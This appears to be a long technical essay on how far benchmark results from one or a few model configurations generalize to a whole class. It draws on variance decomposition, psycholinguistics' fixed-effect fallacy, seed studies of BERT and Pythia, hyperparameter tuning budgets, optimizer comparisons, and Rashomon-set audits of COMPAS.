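If a model answers 80% of 10,000 questions correctly, the usual standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 10{,}000}$, or 0.4 percentage points. This covers the item and interaction terms together, since they can't be separated with only one configuration. If configurations in the class differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error for the class mean is $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.4^2}$, or about 3.03 points. With a million questions it would still be 3.00. Testing ten configurations on the original 10,000 questions reduces it to about 1.03, with only a tenth as many answers as the million-question test. The 1.03 figure treats the whole 0.4 points as item effects that all ten configurations share.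 If it were all interaction, the standard error would be 0.96, so this simplification makes little difference.

The 3 points were an assumption, and testing one configuration could not have provided them. The standard estimate of $\sigma_c^2$ is the sum of the squared distances of the configurations' scores from their average, divided by $n_c - 1$. With one configuration, the sum and the divisor are both zero, so the estimate is undefined. A score of 80 could come from a class whose members all score 80 or from one that averages 60 and has a few very good members.

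Two configurations are enough to calculate a confidence interval for the class mean, but not a very useful one. If they score 78 and 82, the standard 95% interval is 80 plus or minus 25 points, because two scores give a very poor estimate of the spread.

When we compare two classes by testing one configuration from each, the choice of configuration adds error on both sides. Using the same test for both cancels out the item effects but not the configuration effects. If scores within each class have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so a gap of up to 8 points could easily come from which two configurations were picked.

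### How many members would succeed?

Many class claims are about the share of members that can do something. If a share $p$ of the class would succeed, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn configurations all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound,

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After one failure, the upper bound on the share of the class that would succeed is 95%, because a single failure is hard to reconcile only with a higher share. The bound falls to 26% after ten failures with no successes, and getting it below 5% takes 59 failures in a row. If every configuration tested succeeds, the same bounds apply to the share that would fail.

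| Configurations tested | 95% interval for the class mean, if their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points | Upper bound on the share that would succeed, if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No interval | 95% |
| 2 | ±27 points | 78% |
| 3 | ±7.5 points | 63% |
| 5 | ±3.7 points | 45% |
| 10 | ±2.1 points | 26% |
| 25 | ±1.2 points | 11% |

The intervals leave out the item error and assume that scores in the class roughly follow a bell curve.

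These numbers are reliable only if the configurations are drawn at random from the class. The ten machine learning methods in the 2018 forecasting study all had the handicap of learning from single series. Treating them as random draws would have implied that at most 26% of machine learning methods could match the best statistical ones, but that bound did not cover later networks without this handicap.

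### Many people, few words

Psychologists have argued about this problem for half a century. Suppose an experiment tests whether people read nouns faster than verbs, using 20 nouns and 20 verbs. A conventional analysis treats the participants as a sample of people in general but treats the 40 words as the only words of interest. A significant result means that other people would probably read *these* nouns faster than *these* verbs. It is weak evidence about nouns and verbs in general, since a few of the nouns may just have been easy to read.

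In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Clark, a psychologist of language, criticized researchers for drawing the general conclusion anyway. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace this criticism to work by Coleman in 1964. They argue that researchers have to model words as random variables, as they do people, because nobody could list all possible words and sentences.

Clark's remedy combined two test statistics, $F_1$, which measures how consistent an effect is across people, and $F_2$, which measures how consistent it is across words:

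$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}.$$

The result is always smaller than either of the two, so an effect has to be strong across both people and items to be significant. Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) include an effect that was significant across people and nearly significant across items, but had a p-value of 0.195 on the combined test.

How much this matters depends on how much the words differ. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson ran simulations and found that, in extreme cases, $F_1$ or $F_2$ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, so a test meant to give them 5% of the time would give them at least half the time. They also found that the combined test was too conservative when the words differed little.

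A typical benchmark study has thousands of items but only one or two models from each class, so the models are the small sample, as the 20 nouns were.

### What counts as another measurement of the same thing?

In the 1960s, Lee Cronbach and colleagues worked on a more general version of this problem in educational testing. Their generalizability theory concerns how well a set of observations estimates a person's "universe" score. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) uses this term for the average the person would get across all the conditions the investigator would accept as a fair measurement.

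In an example from Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, students write essays on several prompts and several raters mark them. The variance of the marks splits into seven parts: one each for students, prompts and raters, one for the interaction between each pair of these, and one that combines the three-way interaction with all other sources of error. A test of language models has the same structure, with configurations in place of students, questions in place of essay prompts, and different wordings of the instructions in place of raters. Researchers who estimate all seven parts can work out whether their next study should add models, questions or wordings.

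Once a large study has measured $\sigma_c$ for a class on some benchmark, a researcher with a single configuration can use that figure to put an error bar on the class mean. The figure has to come from the population the claim is about, though. The noise floor of 0.208 points that Zhao and colleagues measured covers only changes of seed, so it would be far too small for a claim about Transformers in general.

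The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* explains that an investigator can choose to treat the conditions of a measurement as fixed or random. A researcher who treats the configuration as fixed may report a small error, but must then limit the conclusion to that configuration.

In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Tal Yarkoni argued that psychologists routinely draw a broad conclusion but report the small error that applies only to a narrower one. One of his examples was the finding that people who describe a face in words are then worse at recognizing it. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 participants, but they all used the same video of a bank robbery, so they got a precise estimate for that video alone. Adding participants could not show what would happen with other faces, just as testing one configuration on a million questions could not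 show how other configurations would score. Yarkoni recommended deliberately varying features such as the video and including them in the statistical analysis, or making narrower claims.

The replies disagreed about whether this was realistic. *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022) objects that nobody can sample from the universe of ways to measure a psychological concept, because that universe can't be defined, and that such concepts don't reduce to their measurements. The first objection applies to model classes too, since nobody can list all the possible Transformers. But without a defined universe there is no average Transformer to make claims about, so the objection doesn't make such claims any safer.

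*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) doubts that more varied samples will make findings more general. It argues that generality comes from a theory that explains what different cases have in common, and that past observations are an especially poor guide in psychology because people behave differently once they know more. Model classes can also change in response to findings about them. Researchers designed PatchTST, a new Transformer, in response to the result that Transformers forecast worse than a linear model.

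*We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) calls Yarkoni's pessimism unwarranted and recommends gradual improvements, including analyses that pool many studies. It is probably the most practical of the replies for benchmark research, where researchers can often try a second and third configuration but cannot test a representative sample. Pooling does not help if all the studies tested much the same configurations.

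### Resampling 25 versions of BERT

For a training procedure, the random draws are real, because the seed is a random number. Sellam and colleagues designed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap for this case and tried it on their 25 BERT checkpoints. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. This version draws both checkpoints and test items:

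1. Put the models' answers in a table with one row for each item and one column for each checkpoint.
2. Draw 25 columns at random with replacement, so that some checkpoints appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw as many rows as the test has items, also with replacement.
4. Score each drawn checkpoint on the drawn items and average the 25 scores.
5. Repeat many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions). The spread of the averages estimates the error from checkpoints and items together.

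To compare two procedures, the researcher records the difference between their averages in each repetition. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the supposedly better procedure does worse. If every checkpoint of one procedure is a modified version of a checkpoint of the other, the researcher uses the same drawn columns for both. This pairing removes much of the noise, because a checkpoint that starts out unusually good or bad affects both averages.

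Pairing let Sellam and colleagues detect a small gain with only five seeds. BERT's accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, rose from 83.7% after one million training steps to 84.4% after two million. The two sets of resampled scores overlapped considerably, but the difference between paired scores was almost always positive, with a p-value below 0.001.

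With only one checkpoint, the second step returns the same column every time. The program would still produce an interval, but it would reflect only the choice of items. The error shrinks with more checkpoints, since an ordinary bootstrap of $n_c$ scores gives $(n_c-1)/n_c$ of the correct variance due to seeds, which is half with two checkpoints and 96% with 25.

A comparison with somebody else's single checkpoint can account for variation on only one side. On the second version of SQuAD, the BERT models trained by Sellam and colleagues scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher than the original BERT (95% confidence interval). The interval accounts for random variation among the new checkpoints but not for variation in the original, about which they write that "we cannot make any claims". The result therefore shows that their training procedure beats Google's checkpoint, but not that it beats the procedure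 that produced that checkpoint.

### One seed could have shown almost any level of bias

Their main example is gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The Winogender test has 720 sentences about 60 occupations. Its bias score is the correlation, $r$, between how strongly the system links each occupation to one gender and that occupation's actual gender balance in the United States. A score of zero means the system's errors don't follow gender stereotypes.

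Accuracy hardly varied with the seed, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with one checkpoint would have estimated the procedure's accuracy quite well, but could have reported either very little bias or a great deal. So $\sigma_c$ can be small for one measure and large for another, even with the same models and test sentences.

Part of that range came from training a small classifier on top of each BERT model. To check how much, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 classifiers on each of five checkpoints. The average bias was 0.368 for one seed and 0.571 for another (p = 0.009), so the seed used to train BERT also mattered.

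Further training on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped, a treatment for the bias, lowered the average score by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). The gap between the two untreated seeds was larger than this, so comparing a treated checkpoint with an untreated one from a different seed could easily have hidden the effect or made it look twice as large.

Training BERT on the altered text from the beginning seemed to work even better, with an average of 0.192 against 0.256 for the shorter treatment. Whether that difference is convincing depends on what the bootstrap redraws:

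| What the bootstrap redraws | p-value |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

An analysis of the checkpoints alone would have found strong evidence for the longer treatment, and that conclusion would be reasonable for these 60 occupations. The evidence is weak for occupations in general, because about one repetition in eight gave the opposite result. The p-values also suggest that the choice of occupations added more error than the choice of seeds. Testing more occupations would therefore probably have helped more than adding checkpoints, unlike in the example with 10,000 questions.

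The random seed matters more when the test differs from the training data. On HANS, a set of sentences designed to catch models that rely on superficial clues, accuracy on the hardest kind of example varied by nearly 20 points depending on the seed. On most ordinary tests, models trained from different seeds gave the same answer to around 90% or more of the questions.

### Fifty runs of small language models

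BERT fills in missing words, whereas most current language models, including Pythia, write text one token at a time. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) combines 45 newly trained versions of the Pythia models with five existing ones. This gives ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds for models of the same size. On the four tasks where all the models did better than chance, van der Wal and colleagues found only two runs with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. Both runs trained models with 410 million parameters, and they were the only runs in which training error spiked.

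Two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both were among the ten largest models. Someone who trained only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from only ten runs, and its 95% interval is about 3% to 56%. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier, so their rate is probably below about 7% if all four smaller sizes are equally reliable. A researcher with one run can at least check it for spikes.

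Models with similar accuracy still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. The interaction term in the formula is therefore large. It has little effect on an average over thousands of questions, because it shrinks with every added question, but it matters a great deal for claims about particular questions. If a report claims that "Pythia models can't answer this", a Pythia model with a different seed might well answer it.

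Scores for gender bias also varied widely here, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests, with too few or badly written items, rather than to real differences between the models. This is plausible because the variance of scores across seeds measures $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{cx}^2/n_x$. The second term can be large on a short test, which makes the models look more different than they are. The same effect might explain some of the spread on Winogender, where the score depends on only 60 occupations.

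The Pythia results come from models far smaller than those in commercial use, and only the seed varied. Other design choices can affect results much more than the seed does. When Moretti and colleagues added series-specific parameters to a Transformer, its error in predicting electricity use changed by more than 15 times the standard deviation between seeds. An error bar based on seeds would have been far too small to cover that change.

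### An average over which Transformers?

The main objection to all these calculations is that published configurations are not a random sample. According to *Mixed and Nested Models*, a textbook chapter for psychologists, the levels of a random factor are drawn at random, and a replication would draw new ones. Researchers don't choose architectures that way. The chapter allows generalizations beyond levels that the experimenter chose, but calls them subjective.

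Psychologists often ignore this condition as well. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, a recent tutorial, describes the stimuli in an experiment as "only a random sample" of those the researchers could have presented, but Schuurman, summarizing the later debate, points out that researchers do not always select them randomly. Critics of Clark argued that the ordinary test across people can be good enough if researchers carefully match the items between conditions. The equivalent for models is to change one component and keep everything else the same, which helps estimate that component's effect but not the average score of the class.

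There is no agreed way to weight the members of a class such as "Transformers", so even the winner of a comparison can be unclear. With a window of 336 steps on the Traffic data, FEDformer's error was 0.597, PatchTST's was 0.367 and the linear model's was 0.410. If every Transformer performed like one of the first two, more than 81% would have to perform like PatchTST for the class average to beat the linear model. Further tests of these three models could not show whether that many do.

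Configurations also tend to resemble each other, because researchers copy successful designs. If any two configurations in a study have a correlation of $\rho$ between their effects, $n_c$ of them are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n_c}{1 + (n_c - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten configurations count as 1.8. In the earlier example the error from configurations would then be 2.2 points instead of 0.95, and even an unlimited number of similar models could not bring it below 2.1.

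Selection adds a bias that more data may not reduce. If researchers try ten settings whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and publish the best, the published score will be about 4.6 points above the average of those settings. Untuned baselines may be biased in the other direction. The direction of such a bias is sometimes easy to guess, but its size is usually hard to estimate.

A study can still define a smaller population and sample from that. The population could be all the seeds of one recipe, all settings within stated ranges, or all the models on a public list on a certain date. Because a list is finite, ten models drawn at random from a list of 40 estimate its average with an error about 13% smaller than the usual formula gives, and a study that tests all 40 has no error from the choice of models. The result is an average for that list, which may be all that someone choosing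 from it needs.

If configurations can't be drawn at random, picking very different ones is often better than picking similar ones, because it is more likely to reveal an exception. This does not produce a valid confidence interval, but the formula is still useful as a warning, because a claim that would be too uncertain with random draws is unlikely to be safer with configurations chosen for convenience.

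A single result can still improve our estimate of a class's average. Suppose that estimate had an error of 10 points before the test. If configurations differ by 3 points, one randomly drawn score reduces the error to 2.9. If they differ by 20 points, the error only falls to 8.9. One score can therefore greatly improve our estimate for a uniform class, but we need other evidence that the class is uniform.

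## Can one configuration show the limits of its class?

One configuration can bound the limits of its class from one side only. A score of 80 proves that the best member of the class scores at least 80, but another member may score higher. Similarly, if one accurate model ignores a person's age, then a model in that class can be accurate without using age, but others that are just as accurate may depend on it heavily. The class average doesn't show the highest score or the heaviest reliance on age among its members.

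### The best of several attempts

Many published scores are already the best of several attempts, because researchers try a number of hyperparameter settings and keep the one that does best on validation data, which they set aside for this purpose. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how the best score depends on the number of attempts in a random search, which draws each setting at random from ranges the researcher chooses. If one random setting has the score $V$, then $n$ of them all score $v$ or less with probability $P(V \le v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

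$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\left[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\right].$$

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already proposed an "expected best of $n$" for comparing architectures.

Suppose a model scores 60, 65, 70, 75 or 80, each with equal probability, depending on its settings. With two trials, the better score is 60, 65, 70, 75 or 80 with probability 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 or 9/25 respectively, and averages 74. A rival model needs no tuning and always scores 75.

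| Trials | Expected best score | Median best score | Chance of beating 75 | Chance of falling short of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 74 | 75 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 49% | 22% |
| 4 | 77.2 | 80 | 59% | 13% |
| 10 | 79.4 | 80 | 89% | 1% |

The tuned model's expected score is below the rival's after one or two trials and above it after three. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) recommends the median instead, partly because it is easier to interpret. The tuned model's median score equals the rival's after two trials and doesn't exceed it until four.

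Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossover with real models. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network on a test that sorts sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the neural network had the higher expected accuracy with more. After 50 trials, the best score was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. A training run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU and 39 seconds for the network on a GPU, so logistic regression would have stayed ahead for longer if the comparison had counted time instead of trials.

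The budget also affected whether a published recommendation held for ELMo, an early language model whose output other models used as input. An earlier paper had advised against adjusting ELMo's own weights for each new task. When Dodge and colleagues repeated the comparison, this advice held for tuning budgets between about six hours and a day. With ten days, adjusting the weights worked better, and with less than two hours it was better not to use ELMo at all.

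Readers often can't tell what the tuning budget was. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, Dodge and colleagues found that 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched. If the budgets were unequal, a win is conclusive only if the model with fewer trials won. Giving that model more trials could not have reversed the win, because its best score so far never falls. If the model with more trials wins, the extra tuning may be the reason, since tuning made a large difference for the linear forecaster.

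### Why a search has no upper bound

The formula for the expected best requires the probability of each score, but researchers only have the trials they ran. Dodge and colleagues treat the observed scores as if they were all the possible ones. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the resulting estimate is too low on average. For example, if the five scores above came from five actual trials, the estimate for two trials would be 74, but this average includes pairs that use the same trial twice. Averaging only over pairs of different trials corrects this and gives 75. For three trials, the same correction raises the estimate from 76 to 77.5.

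This removes the bias but not the uncertainty. Tang and colleagues simulated searches of 50 trials and used the bootstrap to calculate 95% confidence intervals. For the expected best of 20 trials, those intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Resampling can't produce a score higher than the best one observed, so it can't represent what a luckier search would have found. Lourie and colleagues compared two samples of 25 trials for the same pair of text classifiers. In one sample, the more complex classifier overtook the simpler one after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator, but in the other it never did.

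A simple calculation shows why no amount of random search settles the upper limit. Suppose a researcher has run $N$ trials and runs $m$ more. If there are no ties, every trial is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the chance of a new record is

$$\frac{m}{N+m}.$$

Doubling the number of trials gives an even chance of beating the record, whether the first round had 50 trials or 5,000. The calculation also doesn't limit how large the improvement could be, because a rare setting with a far better score doesn't affect the results until a trial uses it.

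Lourie and colleagues devised confidence bands for the median best score that are valid for any continuous distribution of scores. The upper band soon becomes useless as the number of tuning trials grows, because it then allows any score. In their experiments, putting an upper bound on the best of $k$ trials with 80% confidence took about $6.25k$ trials. Bounding what 100 trials could achieve would therefore take about 625, and no finite number would bound what unlimited tuning could achieve. Comparing models tuned with a limited number of trials is easier. With 48 trials of each model, Lourie and colleagues found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor.

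To put an upper limit on a class, researchers have to assume something about the settings they haven't tried. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, assume that the loss forms a smooth bowl around the best settings. If the lowest possible loss is $\alpha$, the settings with a loss below $y$ then fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $(y-\alpha)^{\gamma/2}$. Here $\gamma$ is the effective number of hyperparameters, which leaves out those that make no difference near the optimum. The chance that a random trial has a loss of $y$ or less is

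$$F(y) = \left(\frac{y-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Lourie and colleagues add random noise to allow for different seeds. They can then fit the curve to the better scores from a search and calculate a confidence interval for $\alpha$, even if no trial got that low. Without the noise, the formula implies that the gap between the best loss found and $\alpha$ shrinks roughly as $k^{-2/\gamma}$ after $k$ trials. Halving the gap takes twice as many trials if there are two effective hyperparameters, and eight times as many if there are six.

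The assumption worked well for three small models, including a language model with 33 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 configurations of each, and the fitted curves closely matched the actual scores. When they used only 48 of those trials, the bands built without the assumption became useless after 8 trials, while those built with it extended past 48. The method still involves judgement, since they decided by eye which scores were close enough to the optimum for the curve to apply. The limit also applies only to the ranges searched. Tuning the learning rates of the early forecasting Transformers, for example, could not have shown how much better a Transformer would do with its input cut into patches.

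For large neural networks, cost is the main obstacle. Lourie and colleagues write that extensive hyperparameter search "becomes impossible at scale", and few developers could afford to train a leading language model 48 times. Developers instead tune smaller models and extrapolate, but researchers were still disputing that extrapolation in the optimizer re-tests of 2025.

Even the lower bound needs some care, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Testing the winning configuration again on new data corrects for this. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of skipping this step and tuning on the test data itself. On two small image datasets and three language tasks, this biased the scores but left the ranking of the models essentially the same. Luck therefore matters more for a claim that some class reaches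 80 than for a claim that one model beats another, provided that both models get the same treatment. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines a related problem by checking, for eleven language models and several tuning budgets, whether the reported difference between the tuned and default versions has the right sign.

### A setting that nobody tuned

A large number of trials doesn't help much if the search leaves out an important setting. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, argue that the choice of what to search may be the main reason why some optimizers have ranked above others. They compared several, including three that build on one another. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its current gradient. Momentum also takes past gradients into account, and becomes SGD if that part is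 switched off. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, divides the averaged gradient $m$ by $\epsilon + \sqrt{v}$, as AdamW does. If $\epsilon$ is enormous,

$$\frac{m}{\epsilon+\sqrt{v}} \approx \frac{m}{\epsilon},$$

so Adam with a correspondingly larger learning rate takes almost the same steps as momentum.

Momentum includes SGD as a special case, and Adam can imitate momentum, so perfectly tuned Adam can't do worse than perfectly tuned momentum, which can't do worse than perfectly tuned SGD. These claims about the limits of the three classes don't require experiments. Experiments are still necessary to find out whether anyone with a realistic budget would find the right settings.

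In 2017, Ashia Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam led to worse accuracy than SGD on every task they tried. They tuned only the learning rate and its schedule, and left $\epsilon$ at its default value. Choi and colleagues got the same result when they repeated one of these experiments, on image classification, with the original code. When they also tuned $\epsilon$ and the momentum setting, all four optimizers in the test had nearly identical error rates. They then tuned all the settings on two tasks from a 2019 benchmark that had tuned only the learning rate. On these tasks, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD, as the theory predicts.

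The default value of $\epsilon$ is typically $10^{-8}$. In four of Choi and colleagues' experiments, the best values of $\epsilon$ ranged over ten orders of magnitude. For NAdam, a variant of Adam, the best value on one image benchmark was 9,475. A researcher who treated $\epsilon$ as a technical detail would have had no reason to try a value that large.

Choi and colleagues used between 10 and 100 trials per optimizer, depending on the task, so the advantage of the more general optimizers doesn't require unlimited tuning. But they chose the search ranges based on preliminary experiments and experience, and they acknowledge that this effort is hard to quantify. They also kept the batch size fixed for each task and expect their detailed findings to hold only for similar tasks and tuning methods.

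They suggest treating Adam with the default $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tuned $\epsilon$ as two different optimizers. On that view, the 2017 results don't contradict theirs, because Wilson and colleagues tested a narrower class. Those results may even be more useful to someone who plans to keep the default $\epsilon$, but they are poor evidence of the best Adam can do.

### Two honest searches, opposite conclusions

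Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, use the same dispute to illustrate what they call hyperparameter deception. They ran the image classification experiment twice. SGD and momentum beat Adam when they searched only learning rates, but all three did about equally well when they also searched values of $\epsilon$. Two researchers could each have run one of these searches in good faith and reached opposite conclusions. The error bars did not account for the choice of what to search, so statistical significance did not guard against this.

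Their proposed defence starts with an imaginary demon that can run any permitted searches for a time $t$ and hide the results it doesn't like. A way of drawing conclusions is safe if the demon could not get a researcher to believe a claim $p$ with one set of results and its opposite with another. In symbols,

$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p\right),$$

where $\Diamond_t$ means "the demon could bring it about in time $t$" and $\mathcal{B}$ means "the researcher concludes". One safe method is to run $K \times R$ random trials, split them into $R$ groups of $K$, and accept only the conclusions that every group supports separately. Cooper and colleagues prove that this works if

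$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{dK}}{K}},$$

where $d$ limits how much the permitted searches can differ. No setting may be more than $e^d$ times as likely in one search as in another.

The number of groups needed grows only with the square root of the demon's time, but exponentially with the size of each group. Suppose each group has ten trials, and one search can make a setting at most twice as likely as another. If we measure time in training runs, protecting against a demon with 1,000 runs takes 320 groups, or 3,200 runs. The researcher would need fewer runs than the demon only if the demon had more than about 10,000.

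The guarantee also doesn't cover the disagreement that motivated it, because a search that fixes $\epsilon$ at its default and one that varies it over much larger values are too different for any finite $d$. In practice, the important step was choosing a sensible range for $\epsilon$, which Cooper and colleagues did by shifting the range until Adam's performance began to worsen.

They then tested a looser version of the defence with 200 trials per optimizer. They drew 11 results, recorded the majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. The majority verdict was that SGD does not beat Adam in 78.8% of the draws, and it was the same for momentum in 83.2%. Both conclusions would be accepted by a researcher who requires 75% agreement, but not by one who requires 90%.

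Cooper and colleagues guarantee that the same method won't support both a conclusion and its opposite, but not that an accepted conclusion is true. A search can be consistent and still always miss the best settings. Hundreds of runs per optimizer are also infeasible for the largest models. Their advice to widen each search range until performance starts to fall is more practical, since researchers can often follow it on a smaller model first.

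### What accurate models rely on

An audit often aims to find out how much a model relies on some input, such as a person's race. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that the answer for one accurate model may not hold for another. They therefore study all the models in a class that are nearly as accurate as some reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, or more accurate. This is the Rashomon set, named after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. If $L(f)$ is the expected loss of a model $f$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is the class, the set is

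$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon\}.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the setting in Adam. A larger tolerance admits more models.

To measure how much one model relies on an input, Fisher and colleagues scramble that input, for example by giving each person somebody else's age, and compare the losses:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ with the input scrambled}}{\text{loss of } f \text{ with the real input}}.$$

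A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value of $MR(f)$ in the Rashomon set.

This range can be wide even in a simple case. Suppose two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are always identical, and the outcome is their shared value plus random noise, each with variance 1. The model $wX_1 + (1-w)X_2$ makes the same predictions for any weight $w$ between 0 and 1, with a mean squared error of 1. Scrambling $X_1$ makes the error $1 + 2w^2$. The reliance on $X_1$ is therefore 1 for a model that uses only $X_2$, 1.5 for a model that weights the inputs equally, and 3 for a model that uses only $X_1$. Auditing one of these models could give any value from 1 to 3, and no test of accuracy on the original data could distinguish them.

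Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles an input only among people who match on all the other inputs. In this example it equals 1 for every model, because $X_1$ contains no information that $X_2$ lacks. An auditor might choose the unconditional measure to check whether a model uses race directly, but the conditional one is better for finding out whether race adds information that the other inputs lack.

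Fisher and colleagues' main application is COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company keeps the model secret, but the scores for Broward County, Florida, are public. They took a broad class of flexible models that predict the COMPAS score and calculated how much the reasonably accurate ones could rely on race, sex and possible stand-ins for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

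A single imitation of COMPAS could not have supported that conclusion. It might have relied very little on race while another, equally accurate imitation relied on it much more, and no one could tell from the scores alone which was closer to the original. The range avoids this problem if the class contains at least one accurate model that relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does, but outsiders can't check that assumption without seeing COMPAS. Even if race is not a dominant factor, it could still affect many defendants.

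One accurate model can still refute the claim that every accurate model relies heavily on an input, or the claim that none does. To confirm the first claim, an auditor needs to know the lowest reliance on that input among all accurate models; to confirm the second, the auditor needs to know the highest.

Finding the ends of the range is practical for linear models and for some more flexible ones, because the search reduces to a standard optimization problem. For neural networks, Fisher and colleagues call it an open problem. Nobody has a general method for finding the network with the lowest loss, let alone the networks with the highest and lowest reliance among those nearly as good. An auditor can train several networks and compare them, but the true range may be wider than the one they observe.

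### Equal on the benchmark, different elsewhere

Even the few networks that researchers train can differ considerably. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They looked for differences between such models with stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't. Some stress tests compare results for different groups of people, some use data from a different source, such as a new scanner, and some alter one example at a time to see whether the answer changes.

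D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the seed, had similar benchmark scores but behaved differently in stress tests. The BERT checkpoints with similar accuracy but very different gender bias follow the same pattern. Although variation between seeds adds error to an estimate of the average, here it is the finding, because a user gets one checkpoint rather than the average.

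The pattern of failures helps show whether a fault belongs to one model or to the whole procedure. D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped predict cancer in the training data, so any model trained to be as accurate as possible would tend to use them. In that case, a fault in one model is good evidence that the others share it. If the training data contain several clues that work equally well, each model may rely on a different one, and a fault in one model is weak evidence about the rest.

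To tell these cases apart, researchers need several trained models and a stress test for the behaviour that concerns them. This is practical for small networks, but developers of the largest models rarely train one from scratch twice, so an outside auditor usually has a single checkpoint to test. Varying only the last stage of training would take less compute but would miss any differences that arise earlier. If a few models from the same procedure disagree on the stress test, that proves the procedure underspecifies the behaviour. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is well specified, because further training runs might produce models that disagree.

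## When is one configuration enough?

One configuration is enough when we already have good reason to believe that the members of its class are alike in the property being tested. The test can't provide that reason, and without it even many agreeing results may not be enough.

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases a vast number of instances, with no known exception, count for very little. When a competent chemist reports the properties of a new substance, we expect every other sample to have them. But if a reliable witness reported catching and examining a grey crow in some unexplored region, we would believe the report even if every crow anyone had seen before was black.

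A small calculation gives part of the answer. Suppose there is a probability $h$ that a class is uniform, so that either all its members can do a task or none can, with equal chances. If the class isn't uniform, any share of its members from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be able to do it. After one success, the probability that the next member also succeeds is

$$h + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-h).$$

With $h=0.9$, this probability is 97%. With $h=0$, even 20 successes in a row raise it only to 21/22, or 95%. The contrast is much greater for the claim that *every* member succeeds. In a class of 1,000, if $h=0.9$, one success makes that claim 90% likely, while if $h=0$, 20 successes make it only 2% likely. The single success leaves $h$ at 0.9 because it was equally likely in both kinds of class.

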